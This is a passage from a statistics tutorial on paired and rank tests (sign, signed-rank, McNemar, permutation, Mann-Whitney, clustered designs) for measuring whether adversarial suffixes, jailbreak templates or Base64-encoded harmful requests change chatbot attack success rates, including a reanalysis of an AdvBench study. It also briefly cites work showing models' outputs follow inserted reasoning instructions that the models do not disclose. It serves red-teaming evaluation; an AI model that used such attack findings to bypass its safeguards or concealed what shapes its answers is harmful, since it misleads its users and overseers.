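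The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the sizes of the changes. The tester drops any zeros, ranks the remaining $m$ differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the rises ($W^+$) and of the falls ($W^-$). The single fall here is the smallest change, so $W^-$ is 1. Only 4 of the 256 ways of assigning signs to the ranks give a result at least this extreme, so the p-value is 0.016. If the fall had been 0.40, the largest change, $W^-$ would be 8 and the p-value 0.20, while the sign test would still give 0.070. For larger samples, software uses a normal approximation in which $W^+$ has mean $m(m+1)/4$ and variance $m(m+1)(2m+1)/24$.

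Neither test can give a two-sided p-value below $2/2^m$, so both need at least six non-zero differences to reach 0.05.

The signed-rank calculation assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a change of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the suffix has no effect at all, symmetry follows because swapping the labels "with" and "without" would make no difference. If the null hypothesis is only that the typical change is zero, symmetry is an extra assumption, and a suffix can easily violate it.

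When the changes are asymmetric, the sign test and the signed-rank test can even give significant results in opposite directions. For example, suppose the score rises by about 0.1 on 120 of 200 prompts and falls by about 0.4 on the other 80. The sign test finds significantly more rises than falls (p ≈ 0.006), while the signed-rank test finds a significant change *downwards* (p ≈ 0.0007), because the 80 falls occupy the 80 highest ranks. Both results are correct, because the tests measure different things. The sign test depends on how many prompts became more harmful, which is most of them. The signed-rank test depends on how often the changes of two randomly chosen prompts add up to a positive number, which is only 36% of the time. A tester who expects asymmetric changes has to decide beforehand which of these two measures defines "more harmful".

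Unlike the U test, the signed-rank test also depends on the scale of the scores. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is larger than one from 0.01 to 0.05 in probability but smaller in log-odds, so converting the scores can change the ranks and the p-value. On a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, the researcher has to judge whether going from 1 to 3 is as large a change as going from 3 to 5. The sign test avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of each change.

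### Prompts that don't change

Dropping the zero differences changes the question being tested. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning that three models write before they answer. Each sentence was an instruction to leave out an item that the model nearly always included, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each query, they generated 100 answers per condition and recorded the share that included the item. They applied one-sided signed-rank and sign tests to the non-zero differences in this share between conditions.

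According to the paper's text, every comparison had 46 non-zero differences and all 46 were negative, though its table lists 50 pairs for one of the two kinds of hint. The reported p-values are all below $10^{-14}$. (With 46 differences the smallest possible exact value is $2^{-46}$, or $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$, so the bound is slightly too strong, but nothing hangs on it.)

Both p-values would be the same if the insertions had left another 4,600 queries unchanged, because both tests drop zero differences. The null hypothesis therefore concerns only queries whose results changed, and rejecting it means that falls were more common than rises among those queries. It doesn't show how many queries the insertion affects. This limitation hardly matters for Hao and colleagues, whose median reductions ranged from 58 to 95 percentage points, but it matters a great deal for a weak attack on a well-defended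 chatbot, where most prompts score zero in both conditions.

The statistician John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros along with the other differences, then leaving them out of the sums. He wanted to fix a problem with dropping zeros before ranking, which is that the p-value can fall when the evidence gets weaker. For the thirteen differences 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18, dropping the zero gives a one-sided p-value of 0.017 for an increase. Subtracting 0.5 from every difference can only weaken the evidence for an increase, yet the p-value falls to 0.013 because the former zero now counts and raises the other ranks. Pratt's version avoids this. When there are very many zeros, though, it gives all the real changes nearly equal ranks and becomes much like a sign test, so it doesn't measure how common the changes are either. The tester can report the number of unchanged prompts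 and the average change over all prompts, including the zeros.

### Yes/no outcomes and the McNemar test

If the judge only decides whether an attack succeeded, the sign test becomes the *McNemar test*. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and the chatbot complies with 30 of them without a suffix and 40 with one. An unpaired comparison of 30% and 40% gives a p-value of about 0.14. The same totals can result from very different patterns of change in the responses to individual requests.

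| | Few outcomes change | Many outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both conditions | 28 | 10 |
| Succeeds only with the suffix | 12 | 30 |
| Succeeds only without it | 2 | 20 |
| Succeeds in neither | 58 | 40 |
| Correlation between conditions | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.013 | 0.20 |

The McNemar test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the suffix has no effect, a change in either direction is equally likely, so a 12 to 2 split is like getting 12 heads in 14 coin tosses, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.013. For a 30 to 20 split, the p-value is 0.20. This is higher than the unpaired test's 0.14, mostly because the exact McNemar test is more conservative than the large-sample formula used for the unpaired test. A large-sample McNemar test gives 0.16 for the same split, and the remaining difference comes from the slightly negative correlation between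 outcomes in the two conditions. If those outcomes were independent, the expected split would be 28 to 18, for which the large-sample McNemar test also gives 0.14.

With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other, the large-sample version compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. When $b$ is 12 and $c$ is 2, it gives a p-value of 0.0075, which is too small. There is little reason to use anything but the exact version, which is an ordinary binomial test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, computes it with a single SciPy function.

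As with dropped zeros, the p-value needs an effect size beside it. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success on 20 problems. Accuracy rises by 35 percentage points and the p-value is 0.039. With the same eight fixes and one break on 20,000 problems, the p-value would still be 0.039, but the gain would be 0.035 points. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the test because the same 164 programming problems appear under every prompt condition, and it also reports the odds ratio $b/c$. In the table above, this ratio is 6 for the left column and 1.5 for the right, although the net gain is ten points in both.

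In the right-hand column, half of all outcomes changed, but the McNemar test found no significant difference. The changes could be ordinary randomness. If every request had a 35% chance of success in both conditions, about 45 of the 100 outcomes would differ between two runs. The suffix could also make some requests more likely to succeed and others less likely. The McNemar test can't distinguish these explanations because it detects only an imbalance between the two directions of change.

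A count of changed answers is weak evidence that a model got worse, because the changes can cancel out. Kübler and colleagues found that storing part of the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B at lower precision changed 9.0% of outcomes over some 25,000 questions and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.000017. An unpaired test on the same accuracies would give a p-value of about 0.04. Another compressed version changed 8.7% of outcomes, but the changes almost cancelled out, and the p-value was 0.60. Rerunning the uncompressed model changed 1.3% of outcomes.

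Since unchanged prompts contribute nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 questions, and the result never varied on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions, nearly half the set, still left 86% and 89% of the changed outcomes for two compressed versions of the model. A tester could likewise focus on borderline requests, provided she selects them using separate runs. But the rise in success rate she measures will apply only to borderline requests and will usually overstate the effect on requests in general.

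### Permutation tests within pairs

All three tests rely on the fact that if the perturbation does nothing, swapping the before and after labels on any prompt leaves the data equally probable. Each swap reverses the sign of that prompt's difference. The *paired permutation test* applies this directly to whatever summary the tester chooses, usually the mean difference. The tester computes the summary for the real data, then recomputes it perhaps 10,000 times, each time reversing the signs at random. The p-value is the proportion of results, including the real one, that are at least as far from zero as the real one. The test reproduces the sign test if the summary is the number of rises, and the signed-rank test if it is the sum of ranks.

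For the eight changes above, we can list all 256 sign patterns. Four give a mean as extreme as the observed one, so p is again 0.016. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation version for scores that aren't yes/no, because turning them into successes and failures discards information. On yes/no scores, they found that the permutation version gives almost the same p-values as the McNemar test.

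The permutation test suits an attack experiment better than the signed-rank test when the mean matters, for example when one catastrophic answer should carry more weight than its rank gives it. Like the signed-rank test, it is limited if the null hypothesis is only that the mean change is zero. The differences must then be symmetric, or there must be enough prompts that the asymmetry doesn't matter.

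### Many answers to each prompt

Language models make it cheap to collect more answers and tempting to count each one as an observation. Suppose a tester uses 20 prompts in one condition and 20 *different* prompts in the other, and samples 50 answers to each. She has 1,000 outputs per condition, but answers to one prompt resemble each other. If two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each carry as much information about the average as

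$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 25.5 and the 1,000 outputs are worth about 39. Ten answers per prompt would have been worth 36, and no number of answers could be worth more than 40.

A test that treats the 1,000 outputs as independent uses a standard error about five times too small. When the perturbation has no effect, the test will reject the null hypothesis about 70% of the time at the 0.05 level.

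The same problem arises on published benchmarks whose questions come in groups. Miller measured it with Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error that accounted for the grouping was 3.05 times the one that ignored it, so those questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88. Paraphrases of one harmful request form the same kind of group as translations of one problem.

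Sending the same 20 prompts in both conditions removes much of the danger, because each prompt's difficulty cancels out. Some danger remains if the perturbation affects some prompts more than others. Suppose the effect averages zero over all possible prompts but varies between them, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of a single score. With the other numbers as before, a test that pools all the answers would then find a significant average effect about 24% of the time.

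The simplest remedy is to average the scores of the answers to each prompt within each condition, then subtract one average from the other. This gives 20 differences, one per prompt, and any of the paired tests on scores will work on them. The extra answers make each average more precise but are no longer counted as extra prompts.

A tester can also *resample whole prompts*. She draws 20 prompts at random from her 20, with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's answers in both conditions, and computes the average difference. She repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. With as few as 20 prompts, such intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow.

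*Mixed models* describe the dependence explicitly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes the score on item $i$ in cluster $c$ for model $m$ as

$$s_{i,c,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \epsilon_{i,c,m}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the model's effect and $u_c$ is a random shift shared by everything in the cluster. In an attack experiment, $m$ would be the condition and $c$ the prompt. The mixed model and Miller's clustered formula agree when its assumptions hold, but it uses one variance for all the shifts. If some clusters are much more repetitive than others, Miller's formula is safer because it estimates the variance directly from the data. The equation also gives the perturbation the same effect on every prompt. For the varying effects just described, the tester needs another random term that lets the effect differ between prompts, or her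 p-values will again be too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes paired and clustered comparisons from a table with one row per item.

Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent can greatly lower the p-value. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on data that included disguised versions of test questions and another on clean data. They sampled 20 answers from each copy to each of 125 questions that had not been disguised this way. The contaminated copy scored 62.4% and the clean copy 51.0%, with a reported p-value of 0.037. Treating all 2,500 answers per copy as independent would have given a p-value below $10^{-15}$.

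### Data noise and prediction noise

How many answers should a tester collect for each prompt? Wang's measurements help here. He calls the two parts of Miller's variance formula *data noise* (from the choice of questions) and *prediction noise* (from the sampling of answers), and applies the split to the difference between two models, $A$ and $B$, on the same questions $x$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A - B \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid x) + \mathrm{Var}(B \mid x)\big]$$

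Pairing reduces data noise, the first term on the right, but not prediction noise, because the two models' answers are separate random draws. The remaining noise is therefore often mostly prediction noise, which averaging can reduce.

Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models with accuracies near 50%.

| Comparison | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
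| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 2–4 points |

The gain can be larger when the two systems are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run raised this to 3.5. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so 36 answers per problem would make the two equal and cut the total standard error by about three quarters. A model with and without a suffix is also a closely related pair, unless the suffix affects some prompts much more than others. In that case, data noise stays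 large and the tester needs more prompts.

Wang also criticizes the common shortcut of running the whole benchmark several times and using the spread of the averages as the error bar, because this captures only prediction noise. Suppose two models each repeat their own answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and the other 52. Their scores would not vary between runs, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

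When data noise is estimated from only a few answers per question, leftover prediction noise can be mistaken for variation between questions. With five answers per question on a mathematics benchmark, Wang's uncorrected estimate was off by 70% even with 2,000 questions, and subtracting the leftover noise removed most of the error. Wang's data all come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and he did not correct for grouped questions, so his ratios are a rough guide at best for harmfulness scores or for prompts built from templates.

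### Choosing the unit of analysis

Repeated answers can be handled by averaging them, but many experiments have several levels at which to average. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, reanalyzed results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, and ranked the models by paired t-tests. The way the data are grouped changes the number of units and the standard error of the average difference between any two models, but not the average difference itself.

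When each answer was a unit (570,000 in total), the tests clearly separated all 15 models. When the 57 subjects were the units, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and three different models could have ranked fourth. When the 100 wordings were the units, the models separated clearly again. A random selection of 57 wordings gave consistent results, so the larger number of wordings doesn't explain the clearer separation. The models' relative performance varied much more between subjects than between wordings. Wilcoxon signed-rank tests gave the same ranks as the t-tests except when subjects were the units.

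Treating single answers as units supports only a claim about this particular set of answers. Treating wordings as units supports a claim about new wordings of questions in the same 57 subjects, and treating subjects as units supports a claim about new subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini consider the subject-level analysis the better basis for comparing models on the whole benchmark. Models with clearly separated ranks didn't necessarily differ by a practically important amount. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a difference of more than two percentage points, the ranks overlapped under all three choices of unit.

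An attack experiment has the same levels. If a tester applies five jailbreak templates to 200 requests and samples ten answers to each combination, she has 10,000 answers, 200 requests and five templates. By averaging within each request, she can test whether these five templates work on similar requests. To test whether templates of this kind work in general, she has only five observations, too few for the sign test or the signed-rank test to reach two-sided significance. To generalize to new requests and new templates at once, she needs more templates and a mixed model with random terms for both request and template.

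## Simulation studies of the test when its assumptions fail

To estimate a test's false positive rate, a statistician simulates thousands of datasets for which the null hypothesis is true, runs the test on each, and calculates the share of runs that reject it. If the true rate is 5%, sampling error will usually leave the estimate between 4% and 6% with 2,000 runs, and between 4.6% and 5.4% with 10,000. If the simulated data contain a real difference, the share of rejections estimates the test's power.

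Whether a rejection counts as a false positive depends on the null hypothesis. Suppose two simulated groups have equal means, but a random member of one outscores a random member of the other 56% of the time (a probability of superiority of 0.56). A rejection is a false positive if the null hypothesis is that the means are equal, but a correct detection if it is that neither group tends to score higher. Most of the Mann-Whitney U test's failures described below arise when the distributions differ but have equal means, equal medians or a probability of superiority of one half. These failures matter for claims like "the suffix makes answers more harmful", but not for the claim that the suffix changed the answers in some way.

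### Equal means and unequal spread

Fagerland drew pairs of samples from skewed gamma and lognormal distributions with equal means. The standard deviations differed by 5% to 50%, skewness ranged from 1 to 4, and each group had between 10 and 1,000 observations. He simulated each of the 448 combinations 10,000 times to compare the U test with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. The table shows the rejection rates averaged over all levels of skewness and spread.

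| Observations per group | U test, gamma | U test, lognormal | Welch, gamma | Welch, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With a skewness of 3, a 10% difference in standard deviation and 1,000 observations per group, the U test rejected in 99% of the gamma runs and 28% of the lognormal runs. The true probability of superiority was 0.56 for the gamma pair and 0.52 for the lognormal pair. At that sample size, the estimated probability has a standard error of about 0.013, so the test almost always detects a true value of 0.56, which is more than four standard errors from one half. Fagerland therefore describes these rates as power, and warns that a researcher interested in means or medians would be answering the wrong question.

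The medians, which he also describes as equal, can only be nearly equal. Gamma distributions with the same skewness have the same shape, so the gap between mean and median is proportional to the standard deviation. At a skewness of 3, the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. With equal means and a 10% difference in spread, the medians therefore differ by about 0.04 standard deviations.

Harmfulness scores on a continuous scale could resemble these gamma distributions, with most answers near zero and a long tail. A suffix that made most answers slightly safer and a few much worse could leave the mean unchanged, yet with enough outputs a U test would show significantly lower scores for the perturbed answers. Unlike judge scores, though, Fagerland's distributions have no upper limit.

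Welch's test can also reject too often. Wang, Tian and Yan (2024), in *Statistical methods for comparing two independent exponential-gamma means*, simulated protein measurements with equal means and 10 to 75 observations per group. When the two distributions had different shapes, the U test's rejection rate rose with the sample size, as in Fagerland's study. But Welch's test also rejected up to 10% of the time in small samples, and in the two most uneven settings its rate came close to 5% only with about 50 observations per group. Fagerland's two groups were always equally skewed, so much of the skewness cancelled out in the difference in means. It would not cancel in this way if an attack turned a tight cluster of refusals into a wide range of answers.

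*Hypothesis testing for two population means* (2018) simulated scenarios with equal means, running 1,000 repetitions of each. The U test rejected too often in almost every scenario, whether the p-value was exact or approximate. Welch's test was accurate in most scenarios.

The signed-rank test for paired data has a similar weakness. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) simulated paired differences with a mean of zero, using 100,000 samples at each size from 5 to 5,000 pairs. When the differences were asymmetric, the t-test's rejection rate stayed near 5%, while the signed-rank test rejected far too often, and its rejection rate rose as the samples grew.

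### Unequal group sizes

In the studies above, the U test mostly detected a real tendency for one group to score higher. Nowak, Mütze and Konietschke (2022), in *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter*, simulated clinical trials with no such tendency, in which researchers test the accumulating data up to four times and may stop early. Their first simulations used normal distributions with a probability of superiority of exactly one half, so every rejection was a false positive, even if the U test is read only as a test of whether one group tends to score higher. They ran each scenario 100,000 times at a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, with between 144 and 1,008 patients per trial.

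When the spreads differed and the groups were the same size, the U test rejected somewhat too often. When one group was twice as large as the other, the test rejected far too often if the smaller group varied more and far too rarely if the larger group did. Adding patients did not improve the rejection rate in either case.

A large-sample calculation shows how big these errors are for a single two-sided test at the 5% level. With $n$ original and $m$ perturbed outputs, the estimated probability of superiority has a variance of about

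$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_y^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance, across perturbed outputs, of the share of the original distribution that each one outscores, and $\sigma_x^2$ is the same with the roles reversed. For normal distributions with equal means and standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$,

$$\sigma_y^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{s_y^2}{s_x^2+s_y^2}\right)$$

Without ties, the U test always assumes a variance of about $(n+m)/(12nm)$. Comparing the two variances gives the first two rows of the table below. The third row applies the same method, with the correction for ties, to a made-up example with judge scores. In this example, the original answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the perturbed answers with probabilities 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30%.

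| Distributions | Equal sizes | 2:1, smaller group varies more | 2:1, larger group varies more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one standard deviation twice the other | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Normal, one standard deviation three times the other | 6.9% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Judge scores from 1 to 5 | 6.4% | 9.5% | 3.6% |

When the groups are the same size, the error is small enough for many testers to accept. It grows as the more variable group becomes a smaller share of the data, and as that share approaches zero, the false positive rates in the first two rows approach 14% and 18%.

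A test that rejects too rarely also needs a larger sample to reach the same power. Nowak and colleagues calculated the number of patients needed for 80% power in a two-stage trial with five ordered outcomes and a true probability of superiority of 0.6. When patients were split 2:1 and the larger group varied more, the U test needed 306 patients and the Brunner-Munzel test, which allows for unequal spread, needed 264. With equal groups, the U test needed 284 and the Brunner-Munzel test 288.

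### Brunner-Munzel and Welch's test on lognormal data

Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, compared the tests on lognormal data, which are values whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. They gave both groups a median of 1.6 but geometric standard deviations of 6.0 and 1.2, and ran 2,000 experiments per setting. The probability of superiority was one half, but the arithmetic means were about 8.0 and 1.6. A rejection would therefore be correct for an ordinary t-test, which compares means, but a false positive for the U test.

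The U test rejected too often with equal-sized groups, and its rejection rate was several times too high when the group sizes also differed. The variance formula above gives about 9% for equal-sized groups and 15% for a 2:1 split in which the smaller group varies more. Read in order, the labels in the guide's caption assign the wider spread to the *larger* group, but the formula gives only about 4% for that case, so the labels are probably reversed. The Brunner-Munzel test stayed close to 5% in every setting with at least about ten observations per group.

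Motulsky and colleagues also measured power. When spreads and group sizes were equal, the U test, the Brunner-Munzel test and Welch's test on the logarithms had nearly the same power. When both differed, Welch's test on the logarithms had the most power, followed by Brunner-Munzel and then the U test. Welch's test had an advantage because the logarithms were normal. A tester rarely knows of a transformation that makes harmfulness scores normal, and none can make scores on a five-point scale normal. Taking logarithms may work better for answer length, since the guide's examples of lognormal data include the number of words in telephone conversations.

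The case for the Brunner-Munzel test is weaker at stricter significance levels. Nowak and colleagues found that it rejected somewhat too often in their smaller trials, which they link to its known behaviour in small samples at levels below 0.05. A tester who lowers the significance threshold because she is trying many suffixes should therefore not rely on ten outputs per group.

### Tied scores

In *Case for omitting tied observations*, McGee (2018) simulated groups of 3 to 20 observations with up to half of the values tied, using 2,000 data sets for each setting. McGee compared four ways to handle ties: giving tied values their average rank, averaging the test statistic over the possible rankings, breaking ties with a little random noise, and omitting the tied values. Omitting them kept the false positive rate closest to 5%, and McGee recommends it.

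That advice can't apply to a 1-to-5 judge scale. With 20 answers per condition, at most four of the forty scores can be untied, so a tester would have to discard nearly all her data. McGee limits the recommendation to continuous measurements that happen to contain ties, citing an earlier simulation study in which no treatment of ties worked well for data with few distinct values. For such data, McGee suggests permutation tests, among other methods.

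Ties also reduced the U test's power. For normal data with a true shift of one standard deviation, and with random noise used to break the ties, the test's highest power was 77% with 10% of the values tied, 36% with 25% tied, and 19% with half tied.

Some of McGee's results reflect how the software calculated p-values. With three untied observations per group, the U test rejected about 10% of the time, although an exact test can never reject with samples that small. The normal approximation explains the difference. Without a continuity correction, it gives a p-value of 0.0495 when all three values in one group exceed all three in the other, which happens in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements.

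The five-category simulations by Nowak and colleagues are closer to judge scores, and they gave virtually the same results as normal data. With at least 144 observations and a correction for ties, the ties did little harm, and the errors came from unequal spread and unequal group sizes. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, likewise found that error rates depended largely on those two factors and not on the type of distribution. Neither result shows what happens when a chatbot refuses so consistently that 95% of its answers score 1.

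### A simulation that treats the test as free of assumptions

Despite these findings, *How do my distributions differ* repeats the belief that the U test needs no assumptions. The paper proposes a test based on how much two distributions overlap and compares it with other tests in a simulation. The U test's false positive rates in that simulation were between 4.5% and 5.5%, which seems to support the belief.

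The simulation compared a standard normal distribution with 36 alternatives that varied in mean, spread and skewness, at five sample sizes with 3,000 data sets each. For the U test, the paper counted rejections as false positives only when the two distributions were identical. In two other scenarios, the alternative was also normal with a mean of zero, but its standard deviation was 2 or 3. The paper counted rejections there as power, even though each group has an even chance of scoring higher, which is the paper's own null hypothesis for the U test. In large samples, the rejection rates in these two scenarios should be about 5.9% and 6.9%, as in the table above. The two groups were always the same size, so the simulation left out the conditions in which the U test does worst.

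*The robusTest package* took as its null hypothesis that the median difference between a random member of one group and a random member of the other is zero. For continuous data, this means that either member is equally likely to score higher. The two distributions had different shapes, and the U test rejected the null hypothesis about 17% of the time, while Welch's test rejected it between 4.8% and 5.7% of the time. The U test's rejection rate also did not approach 100% as the samples grew, so the test would be an unreliable way to detect whether the distributions differed at all.

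### Language-model scores and clustered outputs

No published simulation appears to have measured the U test's false positive rate on language-model scores. The studies above used medical or generic data, so applying their results to attacks is an inference. This inference is strongest for unequal spread and group sizes, because the error there comes from a variance formula that is wrong regardless of where the scores come from. All of the studies also assumed that observations within each group are independent, but repeated answers to the same prompts are not.

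*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* has the closest simulation for model evaluations, though it concerns average scores, not ranks. The simulation generated yes/no scores in 250 clusters of 8 to 24 related questions. The correct standard error was 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times the one that ignored the clusters, depending on how closely the questions were related and how large the clusters were. In an unpaired comparison of two such groups, a test that ignored the clusters would have false positive rates of about 16%, 22% and 35%. The U test also assumes independence, so its false positive rates would probably be about as high.

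Adapting rank tests to clustered data doesn't remove their other problems. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022) simulated several adapted tests, and all of them had less accurate false positive rates when the two groups differed in spread and when the design was less balanced.

Real model data show how much clustering can matter, but not which findings are false. *PerfArena* (2026) compared the speed of code written by 13 language models on programming problems that each appeared in several languages. It found 42 significant differences among the 78 pairs of models when resampling whole problems, and 53 when resampling each combination of problem and language as if it were independent.

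*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using simulation to plan complex studies and setting the amount of variation from pilot data on the model itself. Someone testing an attack could likewise simulate scores without the effect they want to claim, using the prompts, group sizes and score frequencies they expect, and count how often their chosen test rejects the null hypothesis.

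## Experiments that test attacked models with rank and paired tests

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, used the Mann-Whitney U test to test whether changes to a prompt alter how often chatbots comply with harmful requests. The IBM Research team sent the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, to seven open models with at most eight billion parameters. They could add a safety instruction, an instruction about the answer's format, and an attack to each request. A judge model scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and a score of 3 or more counted as a success. The judge agreed closely with three human raters, but the raters checked only 52 answers, all from one model.

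Each U test compared two sets of 520 scores, one with an addition on and one with it off, while the other two additions stayed fixed. The main tables cover an attack that re-encodes the request in Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The rows below give the ASRs as printed, first with the addition on, then with it off.

| Model | Addition switched | ASR (%), on / off | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
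| Llama 2 | Safety instruction | 22.11 / 31.15 | 0.01 |
| Zephyr-DPO | Safety instruction | 11.73 / 10.38 | 0.95 |
| Zephyr-SFT | Format instruction | 96.15 / 0 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰⁹ |
| Llama 2 | Attack | 24.23 / 0.09 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Zephyr-DPO | Attack | 11.73 / 20 | 0.0003 |
| Zephyr-SFT | Attack | 96.15 / 80.38 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Vicuna | Attack | 8 / 0.57 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| Mistral-Anthropic | Attack | 8 / 0.14 | 0.002 |
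| Mistral-CAI | Attack | 85.19 / 22.88 | 2 × 10⁻⁹² |

Machado and colleagues conclude that ASR is not a fixed property of a model, because even small changes to the prompt can alter it significantly. The largest changes came from the format instruction. Without it, the Base64 attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on every model, including two on which it had succeeded more than 80% of the time. (The scores don't show whether the models then refused or simply failed to decode the request.)

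### Fractions among the percentages

Without the attack, an ASR of 0.09% for Llama 2 or 0.14% for Mistral-Anthropic is impossible, because one request out of 520 is 0.19%. Vicuna's 0.57% is possible, since it would be three requests. But if all three numbers are fractions rather than percentages, the rates are 9% for Llama 2, 14% for Mistral-Anthropic and 57% for Vicuna, which reverses the direction of the effect for Mistral-Anthropic and Vicuna.

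The reported p-values help to decide between the two readings. If two conditions of 520 answers each have success rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, with average $\bar r$, the ordinary large-sample comparison is

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar r(1-\bar r)/520}}$$

This formula uses only successes and failures, while the U test used the full scores, so their results may differ. They are close where the rates are not in doubt. For Zephyr-DPO the formula gives 0.0003, the same as the reported value, and for Zephyr-SFT it gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ against a reported 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The table shows the formula's results for the three rows with doubtful rates.

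| Model | Printed rate without the attack | p if a percentage | p if a fraction | p reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.57 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 0.14 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Llama 2 | 0.09 | 1 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

All three fit much better as fractions. This is an inference, because a large shift from scores of 1 to scores of 2 could produce a tiny p-value without changing the ASR. But the same paper's appendix, in its table for a different attack, lists no-attack rates of 57%, 14% and 9% for these models under the same configuration, which would be a strange coincidence if the fraction reading were wrong.

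On this reading, the Base64 attack made four models more likely to comply and three less likely. Vicuna's ASR fell from 57% to 8%, Zephyr-DPO's from 20% to 12% and Mistral-Anthropic's from 14% to 8%. All seven p-values are below 0.05, but a two-sided test can reject the null hypothesis whichever way the scores move. Someone who read only the p-values would wrongly conclude that the attack worked on all seven models.

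### What the U test compared

The p-values also don't test the ASR itself. An attack that turned every 5 into a 3 would leave the ASR unchanged but could give a very small p-value. The difference can matter in practice. In the row for Zephyr-DPO's safety instruction, the success counts are 61 and 54 out of 520. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.49 for these counts, while the U test on the full scores gives 0.95. Neither is significant, but only the first tests the ASR in the next column.

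The U test also ignores the pairing. Every comparison uses the same 520 requests twice, so the test's p-values are probably too large. The number of outcomes that changed in each direction ($b$ and $c$ in the McNemar test) can't be determined from the ASRs alone, but the ASRs limit the possible values. If $s_1$ requests succeed in one condition and $s_2$ in the other, then $b - c = s_1 - s_2$, and $b + c$ can't exceed $s_1 + s_2$. Readers can use these limits to calculate the range in which the McNemar p-value must lie.

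The finding that the Base64 attack changed success rates holds for six of the seven models, however the outcomes with and without the attack are paired. The McNemar p-value is largest if no request succeeded in both conditions. For Vicuna, about 296 requests succeeded without the attack and 42 with it, so the largest possible p-value is around 10⁻⁴³. It is below 0.01 for every other model except Llama 3. For Llama 3, the attack succeeded on nine requests and the plain prompt apparently on one, which gives a p-value of at most 0.021. Another of the paper's tables suggests three successes for the plain prompt, which could give 0.15.

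The non-significant results are less certain, because the published rates don't show how many requests changed in each direction. For Zephyr-DPO's 61 and 54 successes, the exact McNemar p-value could be as low as 0.016, if seven requests changed in one direction and none in the other, or as high as 0.58.

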